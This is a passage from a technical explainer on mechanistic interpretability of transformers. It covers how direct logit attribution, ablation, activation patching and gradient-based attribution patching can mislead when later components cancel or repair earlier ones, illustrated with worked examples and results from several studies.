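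A component's direct contribution can even have the opposite sign from its total effect. Suppose attention adds 3 to the logit, and the MLP responds to that update by adding $-4$. Attention's direct contribution is still $+3$, but the logit is $-1$ with attention's update and 0 without it, so attention lowers the logit overall. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* warns that this reversal can happen when a later head cancels an earlier one.

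DLA can also miss a component entirely. If a head writes along a direction unrelated to the answer, and a later MLP reads that direction and writes the answer, DLA credits only the MLP. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* makes the general point that direct accounting credits each part of the margin to the last component that wrote it, and that finding where that part came from takes a separate analysis.

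A component's direct logit attribution (DLA) score correctly measures its direct contribution to the final logit, but researchers are mistaken if they read it as how much the logit depends on that component.

### A head whose output disappears

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a four-layer GPT-2-style model with a residual stream of width 512, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. They ran it on 300 random samples from its training data and used the projection ratio to follow each component's output through the layers.

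Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. The residual stream's ratio to this head's output was near 0 before the head wrote, rose to about 1 afterwards, and stayed there through layer 1. The median ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 wrote. Because the ratio started near 0, the later values don't come from accidental overlap with the embedding.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against L0H2's output. Together, they removed a median of 90.7% of it, with an interquartile range of 70% to 113%. In at least a quarter of cases, then, they subtracted more than L0H2 had written.

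To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input those heads use to compute their values, the information they copy from the positions they attend to. They didn't change the input the heads use to choose those positions. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the median opposition from each of the six heads fell close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading L0H2's output through their values. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in the modified run, which suggests that later components also erase some of the output.

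This establishes erasure in the strict sense and rules out the possibility that the six heads write a fixed vector that happens to oppose L0H2.

### What the erasure does to the scores

For 30 samples, Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two predictions at every position and computed direct logit attribution (DLA) scores for the difference between their logits. For the six erasing heads, they scored only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2, which they isolated by subtracting the heads' output in the modified run from their normal output.

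L0H2's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of $-0.70$. The best-fitting line had a slope of $-0.61$, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. This figure can differ from the 91% because the 91% measures removal along L0H2's own output, while the scores measure removal along readout directions that change from position to position. The correlation also leaves about half of the variance in the erasing heads' scores unexplained, so one can't correct a single L0H2 score by multiplying it by 0.39.

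They then built cases in which DLA would mislead. They looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output and found " bottom", " State", " Church" and a double underscore. For each token, they wrote a prompt that it naturally continues. One prompt is about an object in the cupboard and ends with "either on the top or on the". The model predicts " bottom" over " top" by 1.07 logits. L0H2 has a substantial positive DLA score on all four prompts.

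If the head had computed the answer from the prompt, its score should fall when its input comes from a different text. Janiak and colleagues replaced its input with input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and the score barely changed. When they did the same to the four other highest-scoring heads on each prompt, those heads' scores changed greatly.

The unchanged score alone does not show that later heads erase L0H2's output. A head that always favoured " bottom" by the same amount would give the same test result even if no later head erased its output, and it would raise that logit on every text. The projection ratios show that most of L0H2's output does not reach the end of the network. Together, the two results mean that L0H2's score does not help explain why the model chose " bottom" here, and that it overstates the head's lasting effect on the logit.

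Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers, and checking DLA against activation patching. Averaging works well for a head like L0H2, because a constant preference for " bottom" will help on some prompts and hurt on others. But a head that writes the correct answer on every prompt and always has it erased would still have a high average score.

The evidence covers one head in one small model, as the paper acknowledges. No other head in GELU-4L gave such a clear result, and the model has no gated MLPs. But in gated models, the general contraction that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured should cause a milder version of the same error. Each MLP cancels part of what it reads, while DLA still credits the earlier component with the full amount. If so, the overstatement is spread over most early and middle components rather than concentrated in one head.

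### Dozens of components or tens of thousands

Researchers often use DLA to find how many components account for a prediction, usually by ranking the contributions and counting how many it takes to reach 90% of a total. When contributions cancel, that total can be defined in several ways.

Suppose twelve components affect a logit. Five raise it, by 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and seven lower it by 1 each. The supporting part is 9 and the opposing part is 7, so the net is 2 and the gross is 16.

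- 90% of the net is 1.8, and the largest component reaches that alone.
- 90% of the supporting part is 8.1, which takes all five supporting components.
- 90% of the gross is 14.4, which takes eleven of the twelve when we rank them by absolute size.

Oskin made the same comparison with real predictions, counting single neurons and attention channels. The main model, the 12-layer one with the GPT-2 small architecture, has 46,080 components. Over 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, the median count was 53 for the net, 11,974 for the supporting part and 23,971 for the gross. Across twelve models from other developers, the net count ranged from 31 to 330 and the gross count from 3,291 to 210,394.

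The count also depends on what we treat as one component. When Oskin counted whole attention heads instead of their 64 channels, the net count in the main model fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of it rose from 27% to 45%.

Oskin argues for the net, since that is what the components together deliver to the output. The gross count is hard to defend because it treats a component that lowers the predicted token's logit as part of the explanation for that logit. But the net count makes a prediction look as if it rests on fewer components when there is more opposition. If four of the seven opposing components in the small example disappeared, the net would rise to 6, and it would take three components to reach 90% instead of one, even though the supporting components hadn't changed.

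This matters for the figure of 53. In the main model, the opposing part is a median of 20 times the net. The supporting part is therefore about 21 times the net, and 90% of the net is only about 4% of the supporting part. Together, the other components add roughly 20 times the net and subtract about as much, leaving a small remainder.

Oskin shows that moving the threshold to 80% or 99% changes the count by at most about a quarter. I would not take that stability as a sign of a natural boundary, because the running total doesn't level off at the net value.

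The running total climbs to about 21 times the net before the negative terms bring it back down, so a threshold of 200% of the net would give an equally definite count.

### Which components a prediction needs

Removing components tests whether the ranking identifies those that affect the prediction. Oskin set the top $k$ components to zero at the position of the prediction, ran the rest of the model, and compared the result with removing $k$ random components. In the main model, removing the top 32 changed at least half of the predictions, and removing the top 128 changed nearly all of them. Removing random components changed at most 5%.

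For 73% of predictions, removing enough of the top-ranked components changed the prediction, and the smallest number needed had a median of 13. For the rest, the prediction stayed the same however far down the list Oskin went. In 11% to 28% of cases in the four models checked, removing more components restored a prediction that a smaller removal had changed.

Removing components lowers the logit by less than direct logit attribution (DLA) implies. If DLA scores measured how much the logit depends on each component, removing a set of components would lower the logit by the sum of their scores. The actual drop was 42% of that sum for 4 components, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64, because the remaining components' outputs changed after the removal.

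Ranking components by signed contribution works better than ranking them by absolute size. Oskin divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. For the top 16 components, this ratio was 5.1 with the signed ranking and 2.9 with the absolute ranking. The absolute ranking includes some components that were lowering the logit. This result supports keeping the sign, but it doesn't support choosing 53 over 11,974, because both counts use the same signed ranking with different cutoffs.

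Freezing the normalisation is also a problem here, because removing components changes $\rho$, which rescales every logit. A change in one logit then combines the effect on that token with an effect on the whole vocabulary. Oskin therefore measured damage by the token's margin over its strongest competitor. The raw logit and the margin rarely differed in the direction of an effect in the main model, but in the released GPT-2 they differed in 39% of cases at the median $k$.

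DLA is also biased towards late layers, whose updates lie closer to the readout directions. In the main model, the later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

### Which components are enough

The opposite test keeps a small set of components at one position, sets every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and checks whether the model still predicts the same token. The kept components recompute their activations from what remains, and all other positions run normally.

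Oskin searched for such sets in three steps. The search starts from the components needed for the prediction. If the prediction fails, the search finds a kept component that has lost its inputs and restores the components that supplied them. Once the prediction succeeds, the search discards every unnecessary component.

Oskin excluded the 12% of 150 predictions in the main model for which the embedding alone gave the right token. For 115 of the others, the search found a set of components that reproduced the token, with a median size of 8. Eight random components never reproduced it, and the eight with the highest DLA scores did so only 7% of the time. A high DLA score is therefore a poor predictor of which components can produce the token together, because it doesn't account for the inputs each component needs.

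| Model | 90% of net | 90% of gross | Smallest removal that changes the token | Smallest sufficient set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| OPT-125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-2 | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 101 | 63,285 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

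These are medians, and the last two columns cover only the predictions for which each test produced a result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the search found sufficient sets for 32 of 60 predictions, probably the easier ones.

The sets are not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually found a set of similar size, but a fifth of the pairs of sets shared no components, so it would be wrong to call any one set the circuit for the prediction. The size of the sets also depends on the replacement value. Oskin reports that using average or resampled activations instead of zeros changes the sufficiency results severalfold but hardly changes the results on which components are necessary.

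Another reason to interpret such small sets cautiously is that zeroing the other components removes the opposing contributions along with most of the supporting ones. Two components that would face opposition many times the net contribution in the intact model face almost none in this test. The test shows that a few components can select the right token when most others are zeroed, but it doesn't show that they can outweigh everything else in the intact model.

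### Is the opposing part upkeep?

If a few dozen components account for the net contribution to the logit, the role of the thousands that cancel still has to be explained. Oskin claims that they move information between layers and keep the stream organised so that many features can share it. On this view, contributions that lower the predicted token's logit aren't evidence against that token and can be left out of the explanation.

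Oskin first tested two alternative explanations for the extra components, that they prepare information for later tokens or that they support rival tokens. Keeping only a prediction's own components at a position did about as much damage to the next 16 to 512 tokens as keeping a random set of the same size, with a ratio of 0.98 to 0.99, which is evidence against the first explanation. Rival tokens do receive support, but only from a few dozen to a couple of hundred components each by the net count, too few to account for the cancellation.

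The positive evidence for upkeep comes from fitting a fixed linear map that predicts a layer's update from the stream entering it. In the main model, at positions it wasn't fitted on, the map accounts for 74% of the update by length, or about 55% by squared length, the usual measure of explained variance. When Oskin replaced a single layer's output with the map's prediction, the model kept the same token in a median of 92% of cases.

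Oskin also looked for opposition aimed at particular tokens, using pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. The results gave no sign that the model actively rejects the losing token, which should show up as more opposition to that token than to others. In the main model, the opposing part was 0.96 times the supporting part for the losing token, 0.97 times for another plausible token and 1.02 times for a random token. Five other models gave similar results. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by about as much as the same operation did for the other plausible token.

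These results are good evidence against widespread, targeted rejection, but weaker evidence for upkeep, because a simpler explanation fits them equally well. A component that writes for any reason will overlap slightly with the readout direction of an unrelated token, and the sign of that overlap will be roughly random. If 46,080 equal contributions had random signs, their sum would typically be about $\sqrt{46{,}080} \approx 215$ times the size of one contribution, so the gross would be about 215 times the net. In the main model, the gross is only about 41 times the net. Real contributions are unequal, so 215 is a loose benchmark, but cancellation on this scale doesn't require the opposing components to share a function.

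The linear map is also inconclusive. It describes the whole update, while the opposing part lies along a single readout direction. A layer can be predictable overall without being predictable along that direction. A more direct test would project the map's prediction onto the readout direction and measure how much of the opposing part it reproduces. If it reproduced little, that would be evidence against the claim. Even a predictable update could matter to the answer, because a fixed map can carry information about the right token.

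Part of the opposition is constant across texts. In the main model, each component's average output accounts for about three quarters of both the supporting and the opposing part. The share is about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels wrote such large constants that the net count fell to one or two components. With the constants removed, it went back to 94. Anyone who uses the net count should remove the constants first.

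The claim would also fail wherever opposing contributions change with the task and affect the answer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes such heads in a transformer that solves Sudoku. According to their DLA scores, each specialised head lowers the logits of digits already present in its own row, column or box and raises the logits of missing digits. For a head that covers columns 4 to 6, replacing its output with its average gave a suppression gap of 1.43 logits for its own region and $-0.17$ for a control. The two-head model for choosing between names also gets its answer through cancellation on the incorrect name, and copy suppression is an example from a real language model.

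Such cases are compatible with Oskin's results if targeted opposition is rare in ordinary text, or if it comes from a few heads whose effect is hard to detect among tens of thousands of small terms. Because of these cases, a researcher should examine the opposing part before discarding it, especially in a task that involves ruling something out.

### Telling a model not to use a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied a task of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 prompts with one word, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious answer. The figures come from a corrected version of the preprint, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first version, from January 2026.

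On 903 of the prompts, the model gave the obvious word a probability of at least 0.8 when nothing forbade it. Its most likely answer under the instruction still contained the forbidden word on 438 of them. Rana computed DLA scores for the word's first token, with the final normalisation frozen. In the last layer, attention and the MLP opposed each other:

| Outcome under the instruction | Attention | MLP | Sum |
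|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Model uses the word | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

The MLPs in the late layers raise the word's logit even without the instruction, so their contribution looks like the model's ordinary answer to the question. Attention in the last three layers lowers the logit, and does so more when the instruction is present. This part of the opposition therefore depends on the task, which would be unexpected if it were only upkeep.

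The last layer's contribution to the word's logit differs by 3.17 between the two outcomes, and the MLP accounts for 2.77 of that difference. The model avoids the word mainly when the MLP raises the word's logit less, which doesn't quite fit the view that attention enforces the instruction and the MLP resists it. In this model the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so the MLP's smaller contribution may be a response to attention in the same layer, to earlier layers, or to both. DLA can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same scores in each.

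The sums are also positive in both rows. The last layer adds about 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit even when the model avoids the word, which is possible because another token's logit can increase more. Unlike scores for a single logit, scores for the margin between the forbidden word and the model's actual answer would show which component decided the outcome.

As a partial check, Rana used patching to replace a single layer's attention output with its value from the run without the instruction. This changed the forbidden word's probability by 0.10 at most. Replacing the whole stream after the second-to-last layer raised that probability by 0.24 when the model had avoided the word. So the instruction's effect is present in the late stream, but no single layer's attention output at that position carries it.

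The study covers one model and only the first token of each word, and the pattern may not carry over to other tasks. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the roles are reversed. Late attention supports the correct answer, with a score of $+0.66$ for layers 30 to 35, and the late MLPs slightly oppose it, at $-0.11$ on the same scale.

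## What do ablation and patching show when updates cancel?

Ablation removes a component's update, while patching replaces it with the update from another run. Both measure how much the output changes. If a later MLP was cancelling the original update, that cancellation disappears too, so a small effect can mean that the update was small or that it was large but mostly cancelled. Removing the MLP's update as well helps distinguish these cases.

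### Ways to replace an update

To ablate a component, researchers replace its update with a value that carries no information about the current text. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average update over many texts. Resample ablation uses the component's update on some other text and averages the effects over many such texts. Activation patching uses the update from one chosen prompt, which usually differs from the original in a single detail.

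All four measure the total effect, provided that every later component recomputes its output. Path patching can measure the direct effect by sending the replacement only along chosen routes through the network, while components off those routes receive the original value. If the only chosen route runs straight from the component to the output, later heads and MLPs keep writing what they wrote before. If the replacement is also zero and the final normalisation is frozen, the drop in the logit is the component's DLA score. Janiak and colleagues' test on GELU-4L restricted the route in a similar way, by removing one head's output only from the values that later heads read.

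In the two-dimensional example, attention writes 3 along the readout direction and the MLP writes $-2.5$, which gives a logit of 0.5. Suppose that attention writes 2 there on an average text and 4 on one particular other text. The table shows how far the logit drops under each replacement:

| Replacement for attention's 3 | Direct effect | Total effect, responding MLP | Total effect, independent MLP |
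|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 (one resampled text) | −1 | −0.17 | −1 |

The replacement value changes the size of the effect and can reverse its sign. But with the responding MLP, the total effect is one sixth of the direct effect in every row.

### Removing attention, the MLP and both

We can also measure the MLP's response using total effects alone, by removing each component separately and then both together. With zero ablation, the example gives:

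| Removed | Logit, responding | Drop | Logit, independent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | | 0.5 | |
| Attention | 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3 |
| MLP | 3 | −2.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The interaction term is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

$$I = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{attention}} - E_{\text{MLP}}$$

The interaction is $0.5 - 0.5 + 2.5 = 2.5$ in the responding version and $0.5 - 3 + 2.5 = 0$ in the independent version. Here it equals what the MLP writes without attention's update minus what it writes with that update. This is the damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measure, expressed in logits instead of as a fraction of the update. For the MLP that combined both behaviours, writing half the negative of attention's first coordinate plus a constant $-1$, the interaction is 1.5. In a deeper network, the interaction also includes the later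 layers' responses to the removals.

Interactions in a real model can make a larger ablation do less damage than a smaller one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. They replaced attention heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt that contains three different names. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the correct name's margin by about 4.7 logits, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore have been lowering the margin when only the circuit's outputs were replaced.

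Measuring every interaction quickly becomes impractical, since ten components can be removed in 1,024 combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing one set of components in advance and measuring the effect of each component outside the set, both with the set present and with it removed. The change in a component's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the set.

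### Erasure and backup can have the same interaction

A positive interaction does not by itself show that a later component was cancelling an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe two simple networks in which removing the first component leaves the output unchanged. In one, the second component erases whatever the first one writes. In the other, the second component is a backup that writes only if the first one's output is missing. If the first component writes 3, the logits are:

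| Removed | Logit with an erasing component | Logit with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 |
| First component | 0 | 3 |
| Second component | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 3 | 3 |

The networks respond differently when only the second component is removed. Removing the erasing component from the intact network raises the logit by 3, but removing it has no effect once the first component is gone. Removing the backup has no effect while the first component is present, but lowers the logit by 3 once the first component is gone. Gong and colleagues rank components by how much the size of their effect grows after the chosen set is removed, so their score is positive for a pure backup and negative for pure erasure.

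### Freezing the MLP while removing a head

A researcher who removes a head but leaves the MLP's output at its original value gets the head's direct effect, which can be wrong as a prediction of what the model would do without the head. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the size of that error within one block. If the head wrote $\eta$ into the stream $x'$ that the MLP reads, and the MLP itself is otherwise intact, the error is

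$$\Delta = m(x' - \eta) - m(x')$$

In the responding version of the example, the frozen calculation predicts a logit of $-2.5$ and the recomputed model gives 0, so the error is 2.5, the same as the interaction. In the independent version, the error is zero. It is also zero in any block if only the MLP is removed, because the MLP's input hasn't changed. Removing a head generally produces an error even when the MLP is left in place.

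For a small $\eta$, the error is approximately $-J\eta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the MLP together with its normalisation. This approximation is off by at most $\Lambda\lVert\eta\rVert^2$, where $\Lambda$ bounds how sharply the MLP curves between the two inputs. Halving the removed update therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values by key, with a marker showing whether the displayed key had been swapped. Across 39 combinations of removed components in five trained networks, a larger gap between the frozen and recomputed scores correlated with worse predictions of the edited network's answers (rank correlation $-0.83$). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations failed on the other 25. Some combinations with a gap of over 10 logits were predicted well, while others were predicted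 badly at 4.5. The gap is a useful warning sign, but the study is a single-author preprint on synthetic tasks and gives no threshold that would carry over to a language model.

### Self-repair and the hydra effect

Self-repair is the term researchers use when removing a component lowers the logit by less than the component's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues documented it in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, and compared each later layer's direct contribution to the predicted token before and after the replacement.

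"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which is the effect in its title. Late MLPs that had been lowering the predicted token's logit also lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't have caused these responses.

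*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to individual heads and to ordinary text from The Pile, a large training corpus. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

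Rushing and Nanda found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Removing a head with a positive contribution sometimes raised the logit. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism or follow simple rules.

Part of what they measured comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and the normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every existing logit. If $S$ is the original divisor and $S'$ the divisor after the removal, and no other component responds,

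$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed what it writes.

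Rushing and Nanda list among their key findings that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. But the average they calculated is the share of a head's direct effect that normalisation offsets, which is about 30% when each token's value is limited to between 0 and 100%. They advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise figure.

The more recent *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) finds a smaller role for normalisation, at least for a different kind of intervention. In four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, the researchers set one or two neurons to the values they take on a statement with the opposite answer. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked in later components' contributions. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because removing a whole head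 usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and changing one or two neurons in this way doesn't necessarily do so.

### Does repair need a backup?

Removing an update also removes whatever a later component was writing in response to it, and this can look like repair. In the version of the example where the MLP responds to attention, attention's direct effect is 3 logits and removing it lowers the logit by 0.5, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 2.5 logits of self-repair. That difference arises because the MLP stops cancelling attention's update, not because it is compensating for the lost effect.

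Rushing and Nanda found this pattern, which they call anti-erasure, in single neurons. They removed a head from Pythia-160M just before the last MLP and, for each token, identified the neuron that made up for most of the loss. These neurons had typically been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal. Different neurons did this on different texts, and none was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. In McGrath and colleagues' larger model, almost all of the response to removing the attention layer at layer 23 of 32 also came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than before. Much of the hydra effect is therefore a loss of cancellation, which doesn't require other components to add a new contribution.

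The best evidence that some backups exist comes from GPT-2 small's name task. Gong and colleagues repeated the classic experiment of removing the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held these eight heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' increased output therefore supports the answer, but it raises the margin by only about half as much as the direct scores suggest.

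The response also depends on which heads are missing. With the three main heads removed, Gong and colleagues' score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. With other sets of three heads removed, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the figure was 40%, which is below chance. The backups kept about 80% of their growth when the researchers froze normalisation, so normalisation isn't the main cause of that growth. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests of four mechanisms, the score had the same direction as independently measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

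Ahmad and colleagues argue that the responses attributed to backups are present all along. They gave each model a statement to judge true or false, paired with a version that changed one fact. One or two neurons carried over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their own value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on the paired statement ($\lambda = -1$), and at each step measured how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ contributed to the verdict. The results were close to a straight line:

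$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, the contribution rose as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of the direction's range. A backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. One neuron in the Qwen model went from opposing the verdict by 5.7 to supporting it by 8.7 as the signal weakened and then reversed, as would a component that writes a fixed negative multiple of what it reads.

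This is good evidence for a continuous response on this task, but it doesn't rule out backups. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so we can't generalize from 52 out of 68 to components in general. A slope also doesn't show whether a component opposed the answer in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. But a contribution that rises from 0.57 to 1.68 also has a negative slope, even though it was positive from the start. Those heads add support when the main heads fail, even if their response is gradual, so withdrawing opposition doesn't fully describe what they do.

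### States the model never meets

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the network into states that no text could produce. An MLP's response to such a state may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour, in which case the interaction of 2.5 might be an artefact of the removal. Rushing and Nanda raise this concern about self-repair in general, and suggest freezing the normalisation, patching single paths, or avoiding zero ablation.

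How unusual the state is depends on the size of the change. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report that in gated models, subtracting the previous layer's update from an MLP's input switches 9% to 13% of its gates between open and closed. The neurons with switched gates account for only 3% to 6% of the MLP's total activation, so most of its activity still passes through gates that did not switch.

Resample ablation addresses part of the objection, because each replacement is a value that the component produces on some text. McGrath and colleagues call it probably the most principled choice, though it takes many samples because individual replacements have very different effects. It also shortened the stream less often than zero ablation in a test of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Zero ablation always shortened the stream, and resampling did so 91%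 of the time. But one component's output from a second text may still never occur naturally alongside everything else from the first. The replacement can also bring in information about the second text.

Neither zero, mean nor resample ablation lets the researcher choose how much of the relevant signal to remove. Ahmad and colleagues show this by placing any replacement value $v$ on their scale:

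$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\mu - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the component's values on the two paired prompts, and $\Delta$ is the paired value minus the original. If attention writes 3 on the original prompt and $-1$ on its pair, then $\mu = 1$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation gives $\lambda = -0.5$, three quarters of the way from the original value to the paired one. Mean ablation with a mean of 2 gives $\lambda = 0.5$, a quarter of the way. If the values were instead 1.2 and 0.8, zero ablation would give $\lambda = -5$, moving the value three times as far as patching in the paired value would. The same procedure can therefore remove part of the signal on one pair and strongly reverse it on another.

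### What matched prompts can and can't do

When an altered prompt closely matches the original, patching changes little except the information that differs between them. Researchers can put a component's output from the altered prompt into the original run, or restore its original output in the altered run, and the two methods may give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one of them in the original run changes nothing, but restoring one in the altered run fully restores the answer.

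Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on this disagreement. If changing the prompt moves the component's output by $\delta_M$ and everything that bypasses it by $\delta_B$, the two effects differ by at most

$$\lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,K$$

where $K$ is the largest curvature of the later computation over the states involved. Both changes are small for closely matched prompts. On a grammar task where the prompts differ in one word, the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task it was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the names, but 0.509 when the altered prompt contained three different names. With those less similar prompts, it was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

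Updates can cancel even when patching gives the same total effect in both directions. In the worked example, the responding MLP is linear, so the two directions agree, but the total effect is only one sixth of attention's direct effect. To detect the cancellation, a researcher has to compare the total effect with the direct effect or remove the MLP as well.

Patching between matched prompts also can't detect a contribution that a component makes equally to both. If attention writes 3 on each prompt, patching it has no effect, even though ablating it would. Khemais states this difference exactly for components that add independently to a score. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while zero ablation removes its full contribution on one of them.

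Suppose a prompt's score is $-1$, where negative scores mean answer B, and each of several components contributes $-0.5$ on this prompt and $+1$ on the paired one. Patching any one of them raises the score by 1.5 and flips the answer. Ablating one raises it by only 0.5, so the answer stays the same. No other component has changed its output to compensate, although the result looks like self-repair. Khemais found a similar mismatch in a trained network. Patching the first MLP's output flipped 85% of answers, while removing the corresponding directions from its weights left 57% of answers correct.

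## Why can gradient estimates miss a component whose effects cancel?

A gradient estimate adds up a component's effects along every route to the output. If a positive effect along one route nearly cancels a negative effect along another, a modest error in estimating either one can be as large as the total effect. An important component can then get a score near zero. In a linear network the estimate is exact even when the effects cancel, so this failure occurs only when effects cancel and the network responds nonlinearly.

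Researchers accept the risk because exact patching is slow, requiring one forward pass for every component tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component. For one pair of prompts, attribution patching estimates all of those effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

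### From patching to a gradient

Let $M(a)$ be the chosen score, such as a logit, as a function of one component's update $a$, with all later components free to respond. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$ and measures $M(a') - M(a)$. Attribution patching uses the first-order Taylor approximation of that difference:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

The two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and the backward pass gives every gradient. If the replacement is zero, the estimated effect of the update, meaning the drop in the score if it were removed, is $a\cdot\nabla M(a)$, or gradient times activation.

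This estimate can distinguish the responding and independent versions of the running example, which direct logit attribution (DLA) could not. If the MLP writes $-5/6$ times attention's output of 3, the slope of the logit with respect to that output is $1 - 5/6 = 1/6$, and the estimate is $3 \times 1/6 = 0.5$. If the MLP's output doesn't depend on attention's, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 3. Both estimates match the drop in the logit under zero ablation.

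### The direct path and the paths through later layers

A change in the residual stream passes each later layer in two ways. It continues unchanged along the residual connection, and it also alters what the layer writes. If $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the $k$-th later layer's update and $g$ is the gradient of the score at the final stream, then for $K$ later layers

$$\nabla M(a)^\top = g^\top (I + J_K)\cdots(I + J_1)$$

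With two later layers, this multiplies out to $g^\top(I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1)$. The first term is the direct path, the next two go through one layer each, and the last goes through both. With $K$ later layers there are $2^K$ paths, and the backward pass returns only their sum.

Now suppose the MLP's response to attention's write $a$ is curved, contributing $-\tfrac{5}{18}a^2$, which is still $-2.5$ at $a = 3$. The logit is $a - \tfrac{5}{18}a^2$ and its slope is $1 - \tfrac{5}{9}a$. At $a = 3$, the direct path contributes a slope of $1$ and the path through the MLP contributes $-5/3$, so the total slope is $-2/3$ and gradient times activation gives $-2$. The true effect is $+0.5$, so the estimate has the wrong sign and is four times too large in magnitude.

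| Attention writes | MLP's true response | True effect | MLP's estimated response | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
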